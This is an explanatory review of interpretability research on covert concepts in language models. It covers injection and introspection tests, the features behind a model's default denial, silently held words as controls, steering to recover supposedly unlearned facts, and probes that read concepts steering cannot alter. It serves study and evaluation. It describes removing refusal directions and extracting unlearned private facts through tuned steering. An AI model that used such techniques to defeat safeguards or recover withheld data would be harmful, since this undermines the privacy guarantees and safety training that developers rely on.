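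The vague question may be easier because the model can answer it from the concept alone, without detecting an intervention. That makes it a weaker test of introspection but probably more useful for finding a covert concept, because then there is no intervention to detect. Telling the model, wrongly, that the experimenters had retrained its weights worked about as well as describing the change correctly, so the model evidently couldn't identify what kind of change they had made.

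An explanatory document can raise one model's score and lower another's. Llama-3.3-70B scored 75.2% with the original wording and no document, but only 37.9% with the document, because it then said "yes" 97% of the time when there was no injection. Those two figures imply that it said "yes" about 73% of the time after an injection, so a "no" had become evidence that a concept had been injected. Qwen2.5-72B's score rose from 55% to 88.6% with the document, which may be why Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found detection in this model when Singh and colleagues had not.

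These experiments varied the prompt widely but not the injection. Each model had a single setting, which covered the middle third of its layers. In the two larger models, this was layers 26 to 53 of 80, at strength 2.5 in Llama and 10 in Qwen2.5-72B. These are raw coefficients, so the doses may have differed, which may explain some of the contrast between models. The design also can't show whether a stronger injection would have made the document unnecessary in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, or whether injecting at other layers would have made "bread" appear in the answer. The late fading was more consistent across the three models, with information about the concept peaking at layer 62 of 64 in the smaller model and layer 78 of 80 in the larger two.

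### The default "no" in Gemma3-27B

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues looked for the source of the denial. They injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B at their best setting, layer 37 of 62 with α = 4, and ran 100 trials per concept.

This many trials are enough to test whether repeating the question helps, which Lindsey's trials left open. The misses were concentrated in particular concepts. The model claimed to detect an injection in 38.2% of trials on average, but it never did so for 63 concepts and did so at least 90% of the time for 55 others. If every concept had the average rate, 100 misses in a row would be practically impossible. Repeating the question will therefore reveal some concepts that a single trial misses, but others will stay undetected at this layer and strength.

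Macar and colleagues divided the concepts at a detection rate of 32%, which put 242 in a success group and 258 in a failure group. They chose this threshold because it made the two groups' concept vectors easiest to separate. A linear classifier given only the vector assigned concepts to the right group with 75.6% balanced accuracy, so whether the model reports an injection depends partly on the vector's direction. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, since a concept detected 31% of the time counts as a failure.

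As with Claude, some of the model's denials contained traces of the concept. The model never detected "irony" or "silk". When "irony" was injected, it denied an injection but said it felt "like a character in a philosophical joke". Nothing in its answer for "silk" suggested the material.

In a test that Macar and colleagues call forced identification, the experimenters write the claim that a concept was detected, and the model has to name the concept. This separates the model's ability to name a concept from its willingness to report one. A correct name shows that information about the concept could reach the output.

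Forced identification can produce a correct name without any recognition, because a late injection can supply the word directly. The model will also name something when nothing has been injected. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5's most likely answer after a similar opening, without an injection, was "elephant". The test therefore needs uninjected runs to show which names the model gives by default.

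Macar and colleagues traced the "no" using transcoders, networks trained to imitate a feed-forward block while splitting its work into separately interpretable features. They ranked the features by how strongly each pushed the next word towards "No" and away from "Yes", and called the top 200 "gates". The highest-ranked gate, at layer 45, is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the injection gets stronger, whether the experimenter adds or subtracts the concept vector.

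Two interventions support the idea that gates help cause the denial. When the experimenters kept the injection but reset the gates to their uninjected values, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs without an injection, the model falsely claimed a detection in up to 25.1% of trials. Doing the same with the 200 features that most favoured "Yes" had almost no effect. The model therefore seems to answer "yes" because its default "no" is switched off, rather than because other features directly promote "yes".

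Resetting the gates had much less effect on naming, with forced identification falling from 57.7% to 46.2%. With the gates reset, the model detected an injection in about one trial in ten, but named the concept in almost half when the experimenters supplied the "yes". Even allowing for names that came straight from the vector, a denial in this state is weak evidence that the activations lack the concept.

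An injection affects the gates through earlier features that suppress them. Macar and colleagues call these features evidence carriers and estimate that there are hundreds of thousands, concentrated at layer 38, immediately after the injection. Each becomes more active as the injection grows stronger in a particular direction. Some respond to a specific subject, such as geological terms for "granite", while others respond to general properties of text, such as interjections. Removing all the carriers identified for the main gate roughly doubled its activity at α = 4. Removing only the highest-ranked carriers made little difference to detection because many others contribute.

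This mechanism would explain why weak injections produce denials. At low strength, the carriers respond, but not enough to switch off the gates, so the model gives its default answer. The information is then present at layer 38 but missing from the reply. The same could happen at higher strength with a concept whose vector activates the carriers only weakly.

The account is incomplete. Across concepts, the main gate's activity correlates only weakly with detection (−0.228, or about 5% of the variation), so this gate alone is a poor predictor of which concepts the model will report. The transcoders are also approximations, and nearly all the evidence about the circuit comes from one model.

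### Lowering the threshold for a report

Macar and colleagues suspected that training a model to refuse harmful requests also teaches it to deny having thoughts. They found the directions that separate harmful from harmless requests in Gemma's activations and removed them at every layer. At α = 2, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and the share of trials in which the model also named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%. False alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Removing random directions instead did not generally improve detection.

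At α = 2, the injection was strong enough for the original model to detect most of the time. But the model tended not to report what it detected, so a sweep would have made this strength look too weak for most concepts.

This table shows how likely it is that a trial contained an injection when the model answers "no", assuming that half of all trials contain one. The Qwen and Llama figures are based on next-word probabilities, and the Gemma figures are based on judged replies at α = 2.

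| Model and condition | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with injection | Chance of an injection after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, no document | 0.2% | 0.3% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, explanatory document | 0.8% | 39.9% | 38% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, explanatory document | 97% | about 73% | 90% |
| Gemma3-27B, unmodified | 0% | 10.8% | 47% |
| Gemma3-27B, refusal directions removed | 7.3% | 63.8% | 28% |

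Even in the best of these conditions, a "no" leaves more than a one-in-four chance that the model has received an injection.

Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector on 400 concepts to help the model report injections correctly. Adding it at layer 29 raised detection of 100 other concepts by 74.7 percentage points and correct reports by 54.7 points, still without false alarms. The vector was the same for every concept, so it could not have supplied the concepts' names. It seems mainly to make the model more likely to assert what it detects.

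Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant, appears to create both the default "no" and the ability to distinguish injected trials from controls. The pretrained version of Gemma answered "yes" in about 42% of trials without an injection and at a similar rate with one, and the pattern in the main gate was much weaker. OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, could distinguish injected trials from controls only after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

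This supports Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' first explanation for late fading in Qwen, though the mechanisms may differ. Gemma's gates lie between layers 45 and 61, starting at 73% depth, while Qwen's "yes" was still strong at 97% depth. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues consider the gates a plausible counterpart to what they saw but haven't tested for the same kind of features. The effect of wording also varies between models. Requiring a rigid "Detection: Yes/No" format suppressed detection in Gemma3-27B but not in the larger Qwen3-235B.

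### Words held silently, without an injection

All these experiments put the concept into the model artificially, but Lindsey produced a covert concept with an ordinary instruction. Lindsey told a Claude model to write a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", and to write nothing else. Lindsey measured the cosine similarity between the model's activations as it wrote the sentence and the vector for "aquariums", using vectors for unrelated words as a baseline.

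When the models were told to think about the word, it was readable in every one tested, and more strongly than when they were told *not* to think about it. This difference usually appeared in the second half of the layers and shrank towards the end. In Claude Opus 4.1, the signal had returned to baseline by the final layer, so an experimenter who read only that layer would have found nothing. In the older Claude 3 models, some of the signal remained in the final layer. Both patterns occur in Qwen3-14B, where "mirrors" fades before the final layer but "denim" is still readable there. The model usually copies the sentence correctly in either case.

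Attention carries words from the prompt forward to later tokens, and Lindsey suggests that an instruction to think about a word may mark it as worth more attention. This simple mechanism requires no self-awareness, and the effect appears in models with as few as 270 million parameters. The simplicity is an advantage when testing how well a method finds covert concepts, because the control will work in almost any model.

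Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, repeated the task in 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They used 50 sentences and 10 concepts, and kept only trials in which the model copied the sentence almost exactly, because a concept that leaked into the text would no longer be covert. They compared the signal with that in runs with no instruction to think about anything, and scaled the difference by its ordinary variation.

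Every model could raise the concept's signal on request. In Gemma3-27B, the effect was small in the first half of the network, rose steeply in the second and peaked at about 90% depth, well past the 60% depth at which the model most often reported injections. An injected vector needs later layers to influence a report, while a reading method needs the model to have already built up the signal in earlier layers. A good layer for injection can therefore be a poor place to look for a concept that is already there.

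The signal's strength depended on token position as well as layer. It was strongest at punctuation and at words such as "the", and weaker at nouns and verbs. Kowalski and colleagues suggest that copying a content word uses more of the activation's capacity, leaving less for anything else. A search limited to the nouns in a reply might miss a concept that is easy to find at the punctuation.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports similar results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with another reading method, the Jacobian lens. This lens scores each word by how far the activation points along that word's direction. These are the same word directions that isolated the reportable part of Lindsey's concept vectors. The Jacobian lens works better than the logit lens in earlier layers, and the two largely agree in the last several layers.

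The experimenters told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung "crookedly" on a wall. Partway through that word, the lens ranked "orange" first at a range of layers, then the rest of "crookedly" in the last few. When they told the model to work out 3² − 2 during the same copying task, the lens showed "nine" and, at later layers, "seven". Without an instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared.

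### The held word as a positive control

These tasks are useful positive controls because the experimenter has not altered the activations and can check that the output doesn't mention the concept. They can test a steering sweep as well as a probe or lens, for example by showing whether steering towards disclosure in general makes the model output the hidden word.

Experimenters can adjust the strength of the control without changing the concept, which lets them find the faintest version that a method still detects. When Kowalski and colleagues told models to think about the concept at intensity 1, 2, 3 or 4, the signal rose in that order in most models. Models could also confine the concept to one part of the sentence, most reliably the end, but not to a chosen layer, so experimenters can't use instructions to test each layer separately.

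A concept's signal may weaken when the model is also working on a difficult task. When Gemma3-27B factorised polynomials with a concept in mind, its accuracy fell from 96% at the easiest level to 11% at the hardest, and thinking about the concept did not affect accuracy at any level. The concept remained readable as the problems got harder, but its signal declined somewhat and was no longer clearly above zero at the hardest level. A method tested only on copying may therefore look more sensitive than it will be when the model is working on something difficult.

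The control's main weakness is that the word appears in the prompt. Lindsey found that statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and their negations produced little or no difference in the signal, so the instruction does matter. But in the Sonnet 4.5 experiments, merely mentioning a concept sometimes activated it almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. A method might therefore pass the test by finding only traces of a word the model has read. The arithmetic task is a better control here because "seven" isn't in the prompt and the model has to work it out.

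A reader commenting on *Measuring Activation Control in LLMs*, a blog post about the 25-model study, suggests that the model may be storing an instruction, such as "side topic: bread", rather than the idea of bread itself. The researchers reply that such a representation is close to what they meant to measure. It would also be enough for a positive control, since the activations would still carry information about bread.

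The comment applies more strongly to the instruction not to think about bread. With this instruction, the signal in most models was near its uninstructed level. The concept may still have been present, because to follow the instruction the model may have to store something like "avoid bread", which could lie along a different direction from the one the experimenters measured. A baseline reading shows only that the activation doesn't contain the concept in the form the vector captures.

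*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes another experiment in which a reading method missed information the model was using. Sonnet 4.5 was asked either to continue a passage set in the past or to say when its events took place. While the model read the passage, the word "past" appeared in the Jacobian lens only if the model had been asked about the time. But the model also used the correct tense when it continued the text, so it must have represented the tense in both cases, though in a form the lens could read only when the question was about time.

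## Unlearned knowledge: erased or suppressed

Developers use unlearning to permanently remove chosen facts, such as someone's private details, from a model. They train the existing model further because retraining it from scratch without those facts would cost too much. They usually check the result by asking the model about the facts. If it replies "I'm not familiar with that topic", the facts may be absent, or they may be covert because the model has only learned to withhold them.

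*Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering* (Seyitoğlu et al., 2024) introduced steering as a way to tell whether unlearned knowledge was erased or suppressed. If steering brings the right answers back, the training can't have erased them. This inference holds only if the steering did not itself provide the answers.

### Invented authors

It is hard to establish which real facts a model had learned before unlearning. TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, avoids this problem by using 200 invented authors, with 20 questions about each, so a model can learn these facts only when an experimenter trains it on them.

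Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B about all 200 authors, then trained the models to forget two of them. The training rewarded replies such as "I don't have that information" over the true answers, and penalised changes in the models' answers about the other 198. A separate language model judged whether each reply meant the same as the true answer. When Qwen had learned the facts in English, its score on the two forgotten authors fell from 93 to about 3 out of 100.

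The study, which covers five languages, also contains an example of covert knowledge without unlearning. Qwen, taught in English, scored 11 when asked about the authors in German. Adding an instruction to answer in English raised the score by 61 points. The model had understood the question and had the fact, but could not express it in German. Such cases would make good positive controls, because the knowledge is certainly there and nobody has trained the model to hide it.

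Xiang and colleagues then compared the model's activations on the same question before and after unlearning. The activations stayed very similar through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and diverged towards the end. This looks more like late suppression than erasure, but they caution that similar activations don't prove the model is retrieving the same facts.

### A vector built from other authors

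To test for suppression directly, Xiang and colleagues needed a direction that stands for "unlearned" without containing the forgotten facts. They went back to the model that knew all the authors and trained a copy of it to forget a different group, drawn from the authors that the first unlearning had left alone. They ran this auxiliary model and the original on the same questions about that group and took the difference between their activations at each layer. The difference points from answering towards refusing. Scaled to length 1, it gives a vector g for each layer, which they subtracted from the activations of the first unlearned model:

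h′ = h − α‖h‖g

The factor ‖h‖ makes α a relative strength. The experiments used an α of 0.5 for English and Chinese and 0.8 for German, Russian and Turkish, and steered three consecutive layers at a time. This steering is strong, but gibberish is unlikely to be scored as a success because it would have to match the true answer.

Steering at middle and later layers recovered more than half of what Qwen had lost in English and about 90% of what Gemma had lost. Although the vectors came from English questions, they also restored some answers in the other four languages, especially in Chinese. Random directions of the same size produced much smaller and less consistent gains. Xiang and colleagues found the same pattern with two other unlearning methods.

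An experimenter who had steered only early layers could have concluded that the facts were gone. The early results may have been weak because unlearning also changed the weights of the later layers. An early edit removes the shift that has built up so far, but the later layers can then add it again.

The activations also suggest why recovery was incomplete. Xiang and colleagues split the change that unlearning makes to question i into a part shared by all questions and a part specific to that question:

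Δᵢ = g + εᵢ

The shared part has about the same length at every depth, while the specific part, εᵢ, grows towards the output. Subtracting one vector can undo only the shared part. If much of the suppression lies in εᵢ, some answers will stay hidden at any strength, and the unrecovered half in Qwen could include facts that are still stored.

### The best strength as the worst case

Xiang and colleagues chose the strength and the number of layers by testing settings on the forgotten questions themselves. This normally exaggerates an effect, but they did it deliberately and described the result as worst-case leakage, the most an adversary could extract with perfectly tuned steering. This number matters to anyone who must guarantee that private facts are gone, because an average over strengths could hide a setting that brings most of them back.

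Chance can't explain much of the recovery. With 40 questions and a score near 50, the standard error is about 8 points. The best of ten equally good, independent settings would exceed the true score by about 12 points on average, while steering recovered around 45 points. But the questions cover only two authors, so another pair might give a noticeably different figure.

The figure is probably too high for a real adversary, who would need to know the right answers to choose the best strength. It could also be too low as a limit on what steering can recover, since Xiang and colleagues tried one way of building the vector and another might work better. A worst case of zero would have been weaker evidence, since it would have applied only to this vector and the settings tested.

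The comparison with random directions was also somewhat uneven, because Xiang and colleagues chose the strengths that maximized recovery with the real vector and used the same strengths for the random ones. A fairer test would also include each random direction at its own best strength. That would probably narrow the gap but seems unlikely to close it.

### One strength for every question

Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, fixed the strength in advance. They applied several unlearning methods to Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to make them forget Harry Potter, Star Wars and Shakespeare. Following Seyitoğlu and colleagues, they built a new vector for each question. They took the unlearned model's activation on the question and subtracted its average activation on versions of the question with the names replaced, for example "Alex Ryden" for "Harry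 Potter". They multiplied this vector by 2.0 and added it once, at the second-to-last layer, as the model began its answer.

For each of 25 questions, they sampled 500 short answers with steering and 500 without, and recorded how often the most frequent word of the true answer appeared. They summarised the scores as an AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen steered score is higher than a randomly chosen unsteered one, counting ties as half. An AUC of 0.5 means steering makes no difference overall.

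| Model | AUC across models and topics |
|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.42 to 0.50 |
| Unlearned by gradient ascent | 0.50 in eight of nine cases, 0.02 in the other |
| Unlearned by preference training or by scrambling activations | 0.62 to 0.95 |

Gradient ascent trains a model to make the true answers less likely, and this version does nothing to protect the model's other abilities. It is the only method whose AUC suggests that the knowledge was erased, but the model's output on these topics had probably broken down. The frequency of answer words under steering was 0.000 in all nine cases. If every steered score was zero, an AUC of exactly 0.5 means that every unsteered score was zero too, so the model never produced a word of any true answer in 12,500 unsteered samples. A model writing ordinary sentences would probably have produced one by accident. The models passed a check on unrelated questions,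 which suggests that the damage was limited to the forgotten topics.

The AUC of 0.02 for Shakespeare in Llama-2 suggests a different failure. If all the steered scores were zero, then the model produced some answer words for 24 of the 25 questions without steering, and steering removed them. Weaker steering might have kept or increased them, but the experiment tested only one strength.

A fixed coefficient also doesn't steer every model equally strongly. The 2.0 multiplies a vector whose length depends on how differently the model processes "Harry Potter" and "Alex Ryden". If unlearning shrinks that difference to a tenth, it also shrinks the steering vector to a tenth. The models with the faintest signal are therefore steered the least. Xiang and colleagues avoid this by setting the steering strength in proportion to the length of the activation.

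Steering at the second-to-last layer also leaves little processing afterward, so the test will probably miss a fact that the model needs several layers to retrieve. In Llama-3, gradient ascent left the pattern of activations for Harry Potter almost unchanged. On a scale where 1 means that the differences between real and renamed questions all point the same way, the model scored 0.86 before unlearning and 0.87 after. The empty steering result is therefore poor evidence that the concept was gone.

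The positive results also need care, because it isn't always clear that the model had forgotten anything. Peleg and colleagues counted a topic as forgotten if the overlap between the model's answers and the true ones fell below 0.10 and its other answers stayed about as good. In five of the nine model-topic pairs, the unmodified model's overlap was already below 0.10. With Harry Potter in Llama-2, one method left the overlap unchanged at 0.131, yet the steering AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.71. Answer words were no more frequent under steering than in the unmodified model, so the rise apparently came from lower scores without steering. This could be mild suppression that the overlap measure missed, but it is hardly a recovery of erased knowledge.

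### Whether the vector brings the answer with it

If an experimenter subtracts the unlearned model's activation from the original model's activation on the same forgotten question, the resulting vector contains whatever the original model was about to output, including the answer. Adding this vector at a late layer might make almost any model with the same output matrix produce that answer, even one that had never learned the fact. Success would therefore show only that the original model had learned the answer.

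Xiang and colleagues took one of their two sets of activations from a model with all the knowledge intact, so the steering vectors could have supplied the forgotten answers. Their best defence is that the questions used to build the vectors concerned other authors. They also used the same vectors for all the forgotten questions. Vectors that don't change between questions can't specify one genre for one author and a different genre for another, so the differences between correct answers had to come from the prompt and the model's own weights.

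A shared vector can still help in a less specific way, by turning refusals into guesses. Some guesses will be right, because a question about an invented author often gives away part of the answer. Before the models had learned anything about these authors, Qwen's answers had a word overlap of 0.44 with the true ones, and Gemma's had 0.37. Overlap is a crude measure that agreed with human judges in only about two-thirds of cases, and the stricter judge that Xiang and colleagues used for their main results would give much less credit for shared wording. But a steered model that guesses is still unlikely to score exactly zero.

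Steering a model that was never taught the facts would show how much of the apparent recovery depends on the earlier teaching. The experimenter uses the same vector, layers and strengths, and scores the model on the same questions. If steering raised the unlearned model's score from 3 to 50 and the never-taught model's from 3 to 10, about 40 of the 47 points gained would depend on the earlier teaching. If the never-taught model reached 45 instead, nearly all the apparent recovery would be guesswork or information carried by the vector.

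The untouched base model is an imperfect control because it has not learned to refuse questions about these authors, so removing a refusal direction may have no effect on it. A closer match is a model taught only the other 198 authors and then trained to say "I don't know" about the missing two. It would have the same answering style and habit of refusing, but not the facts about those two. For invented authors, this requires one more round of training.

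That model would also help interpret the activations. Xiang and colleagues found that the unlearned model's activations did not return to those of the base model, and took this as a sign that the knowledge remained. But the unlearned model still contained knowledge of 198 other authors, so its activations should differ from the base model's even if it retained nothing about the other two.

A model that was never taught about Harry Potter is much harder to obtain. Peleg and colleagues point out that someone would have to train one from scratch on text that provably never mentions the topic, and they conclude that no true reference exists for what a model knows. They instead compared the activations for Harry Potter with those for TOFU authors in the same models, and this comparison separated known from unknown topics in all ten models tested. They did not steer the models on the unknown authors,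 which would have shown how often the method produces answer words when there is no knowledge to recover.

Their vectors raise the supply problem in another form. All the activations came from the unlearned model, so the answer could not have come from a model with more knowledge. But each vector was derived from the question under test and represents the difference that the real names make. Adding it may only promote words associated with Harry Potter, some of which will appear in the true answers. This concern is somewhat weaker because the same procedure did not make answer words more frequent in the unmodified models.

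The two studies ran different controls:

| Control | Xiang and colleagues | Peleg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vector built from other facts | Yes | No |
| Random directions of the same size | Yes | No |
| Strength set without using the tested questions | No, deliberately | Yes |
| Same steering in a never-taught model | Not in the main experiment | No |

Xiang and colleagues could fill the gap in the third row with held-out questions. They could choose the strength using questions about one forgotten author and report the recovery on questions about the other, alongside the worst case. Splitting the questions at random would be less safe, because two questions about the same author can share an answer. The same precaution applies to methods that read activations without steering. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained decoders on some of the forgotten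 questions, tested them on others, and could still read much of the supposedly forgotten information from the hidden layers.

### A signal that is neither intact nor gone

Unlearning can have outcomes other than erasure and suppression. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied networks small enough to trace each feature's contribution. An encoder compresses 16 features, most of them absent from any given input, into a hidden state h of four numbers. A decoder is meant to reconstruct all 16 from h. The researchers trained the networks to stop reconstructing one feature, B, while still reconstructing the others.

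The output for B is the score u·h + b if that is positive and zero otherwise, where u is a set of weights and b is a constant called the bias. Adding a steering vector to the hidden state gives

u·(h + αv) + b = u·h + (b + αu·v)

In this network, steering with a fixed vector has the same effect on B's output as changing B's bias. It can raise a hidden score above zero, but it adds the same amount to every input's score, so it can't change which inputs score highest.

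Samanta and colleagues changed the bias directly. They first took 100 networks where B and another feature, A, pointed in opposite directions, and kept the encoder fixed during suppression. After suppression, the output distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it no better than chance (AUC 0.505). Restoring the old bias raised the AUC to 0.815. With the false-alarm rate held at about 1%, the networks detected B in 36% of the inputs that contained it. The signal had survived behind the threshold, and some form of it had to, because the fixed encoder kept B in the hidden state.

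Another edit replaced the suppressed output with the absolute value of its score. This also raised the output for inputs containing B, but it raised the output more for inputs without B, and the AUC fell to 0.159. Testing only inputs containing B would have made this look like a recovery. The equivalent check for a language model is to ask the steered model about authors it was never trained on. If it answers as confidently as it does about the unlearned authors, steering has restored its tendency to answer but perhaps not its knowledge.

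When the encoder could learn as fast as the decoder during suppression, the length of B's contribution to the hidden state fell by almost 99%, from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias now gave an AUC of 0.501, compared with 0.820 in matched networks with a fixed encoder, and a linear probe's score on the hidden state fell from 0.867 to 0.511. More flexible predictors could still detect some information about B, although these results alone might reasonably have suggested that it was erased.

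Samanta and colleagues therefore treat a small output, a recoverable score and a weakened internal signal as separate outcomes. In networks with a smoother output function, suppression reduced the size of B's output by about 95% but left the AUC unchanged at 0.85. They also found that training only the *other* outputs could weaken B. Similarly, in a language model, the part of unlearning that protects the remaining knowledge might erode the facts that the developer wants to remove.

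A network with 16 features can't show how often this happens in a language model. But Xiang and colleagues updated all of their models' weights during unlearning, so the layers that form the representation could change, as the encoder could here. The answers that steering did not recover in Qwen may be intact but out of this vector's reach, or they may be weakened or gone. A wider range of strengths could help recover the intact ones. It would help much less with the weakened ones, because a larger α scales up the steering vector but not the model's own trace of the fact.

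## Concepts that can be read but not steered

When steering towards a concept has no effect, a probe can show whether the concept is present in the activations. Three studies from 2026 used both probing and steering. In each, a probe detected a concept in the activations, such as a medical hazard in a patient's message, but steering either hardly changed the model's answers or made about as many right answers wrong as it corrected. The absence of the concept can't explain these results, so the cause must be the steering or how the model uses what it encodes.

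### Steering along the probe's own direction

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared reading and steering over the course of training in six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Xun tested eight checkpoints of each model, from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Every task had a known right answer, which in some tasks competed with distracting cues or the model's habitual guess. From step 1,000 on, a linear probe at a single site in the network could read the target variable almost perfectly in every model, with an AUC of at least 0.990.

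Xun then steered at the same site, along the direction the probe had learned:

h′ = h + λŵ

Here ŵ is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, and λ is the strength. The outcome was the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit of any other token. Xun fixed the strengths and the statistical thresholds before collecting the data, and compared each edit with edits of the same length along random directions:

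z = (effect of the probe direction − average random effect) / standard deviation of the random effects

In 43 of the 48 cells, z lay between −2 and 2, and the effect stayed flat across the range of strengths. Four of the other five cells were negative, so the push made the right answer less likely. The only positive cell was in the largest model at step 8,000 (z = 2.49), and the effect did not recur at step 16,000. About two cells in 48 would fall outside −2 to 2 by chance, so the one positive result is weak evidence. The four negative results are harder to attribute to chance because they all came from the first 2,000 steps of training.

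Xun argues that the flat curves rule out too weak a push. That holds only if the grid included strengths that could have had an effect, and the paper gives neither the values of λ nor the lengths of the activations. The pushes seem to have been gentle, because the typical effect of the random edits ranged from 0.004 logits in the smallest model to 0.033 in the largest, whereas a strong push in almost any direction disrupts the output. Matching the length of the random vectors doesn't rule out a weak push, because a push of that length could be too small in every direction. Extending the grid until the random directions also disturbed the answers would have ruled it out.

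One measurement does support Xun's interpretation, at least early in training. In the largest model, the typical size of the activation's component along ŵ grew from 0.038 at step 1,000 to 2.16 at the end of training. A push of λ = 1 was therefore about 26 times the typical size at step 1,000, yet it had no detectable effect. By the end, the same push was less than half the typical size, so the late null results are weaker evidence than the early ones.

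### What a null along that direction tests

Xun describes the null as a test of whether a direction that is good for reading is also good for writing, and not as proof that steering is impossible. This is a fair description of a narrow test. Suppose the concept shifts the activation by δ, the probe reads along w, and the later layers respond along u. For small changes,

- the probe's response to the concept is w·δ,
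- the model's response to the concept is u·δ,
- the model's response to steering along the probe's direction is λ(u·ŵ).

A probe and the model can both respond strongly to a concept even when steering along the probe's direction has no effect on the model. Suppose the concept shifts both coordinates of a two-dimensional activation, so δ = (1, 1). The probe uses only the first coordinate, w = (1, 0), and the model uses only the second, u = (0, 1). Steering along w leaves the second coordinate unchanged, so the model doesn't respond, whereas steering along δ would work. Training a probe favors the coordinate that separates the examples most cleanly, whether or not the model uses it.

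A difference in means estimates δ directly, so steering along it in the same models would have shown whether the failure was specific to the probe's direction. Steering at other layers would also have helped, because Xun varied the strength but steered only at the layer where the probe read best. The best layers for reading and steering can be far apart, as they were in Gemma3-27B.

By the last training stage, the 2.8-billion-parameter model's answer scores separated the two labels with an AUC of 0.968, up from 0.534 at step 1,000. Steering along the probe's direction still had no measurable effect (z = −0.56). The information had evidently reached the output, so the model wasn't simply ignoring it. The model may have used another direction or another site, or the steering may have been too weak.

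### Hazards in patient messages

In a medical study, the result depended heavily on steering strength. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Qwen2.5-7B to assess 400 patient messages. Physicians had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard, such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of these and missed 79, but a probe at layer 23 of 28 separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.982.

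Basu and colleagues subtract the 45% detection rate from this AUC to get a gap of 53 percentage points, but the detection rate depends on how readily the model raises an alarm, and the AUC does not. The gap in accuracy is smaller but still wide, with the probe right for 96% of the messages and the model for 70%.

To close it, they computed the difference between the average activations on flagged and missed hazards, scaled it to length 1 and added it at the last token. They called this activation patching at layer 22 and a truthfulness separator vector at layer 23, so the two methods are almost the same experiment.

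| Edit | Strength | Missed hazards corrected (of 79) | Detections lost (of 65) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, layer 22 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Patching, layer 22 | 5 | 16 | 5 | 11 |
| Separator vector, layer 23 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Separator vector, layer 23 | 10 | 19 | 4 | 15 |
| Random direction, layer 23 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Random direction, layer 23 | 5 | 3 | 9 | −6 |

At strength 1, a random direction did just as well, so an experimenter who stopped there would have reported a null result. Stronger steering had a real but modest benefit, and 76% of the missed hazards remained uncorrected even at strength 10. The net gain at layer 23 was still rising where the grid ended, from 10 at strength 5 to 15 at strength 10, so a wider grid might have corrected more. Basu and colleagues did not run the random control at strength 10.

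The 76% also depends on how Basu and colleagues recognised a missed hazard. They searched the replies for phrases such as "call your doctor", which overlooked advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider. A better search raised the unsteered model's measured detection rate from 45% to 73% and left only 39 missed hazards. About half of the errors that steering was supposed to correct were therefore not errors. They note that the flaw affects both steered and unsteered replies. But they also built the steering vector by contrasting "flagged" and "missed" cases, so it may partly represent a way of phrasing advice.

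The probe's success is also open to question. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages for the study, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient encounters. A classifier given only each message's source would reach an AUC of about 0.83. The probe also scored 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done very little processing. The activations carry information about hazards, but perhaps only as a record of the words in the message. If the model never turned those words into a judgement that the patient was in danger, there was no hidden judgement for steering to bring out.

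Basu and colleagues also trained a sparse autoencoder at layer 14 and set its 20 most hazard-related features to the levels typical of detected hazards. This corrected no missed hazards and lost no detections, even at double strength. They infer that later layers compensated for the edit, but they did not measure whether it faded in those layers. Random features had no effect either, although small random perturbations at layer 23 had changed 14 results. The edit may have changed the activations very little, or may not have reached the model at all.

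### Errors that steering moves around

Steering can also be strong enough to change many answers without improving them. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. Liu calls such an error overthinking if at least 6 of 10 sampled answers to the question were right.

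The overthinking signal was readable but not strong. A probe distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class, and it recognised only 34% of the overthinking cases. A second probe, which separated overthinking errors from correct answers, reached 81.5% accuracy at layer 17 of 32.

Liu then tried 29 steering settings on 1,273 test questions. The unsteered model answered about 65% of them correctly.

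| Vector | Layers | Strengths | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means for each error type | 16 | 1.5 and 3 | −0.2 and +0.2 |
| Difference in means shared by all errors | 16 | 1.5 | −12.1 |
| Probe directions | 14, 16 or 17 | 0.5 to 3 | −3.8 to +1.5 |
| Several layers at once | 3 or 5 layers between 11 and 19 | 1.5 | +0.2 and −1.6 |
| Vectors from the end of the prompt | 16 | 1.5 and 3 | +0.2 to +1.6 |
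| Combinations of up to five directions | 16 | 1.5 | −6.2 to +1.8 |

Nine settings in Qwen2.5-7B, at layer 5 and layers 14 to 18, changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points.

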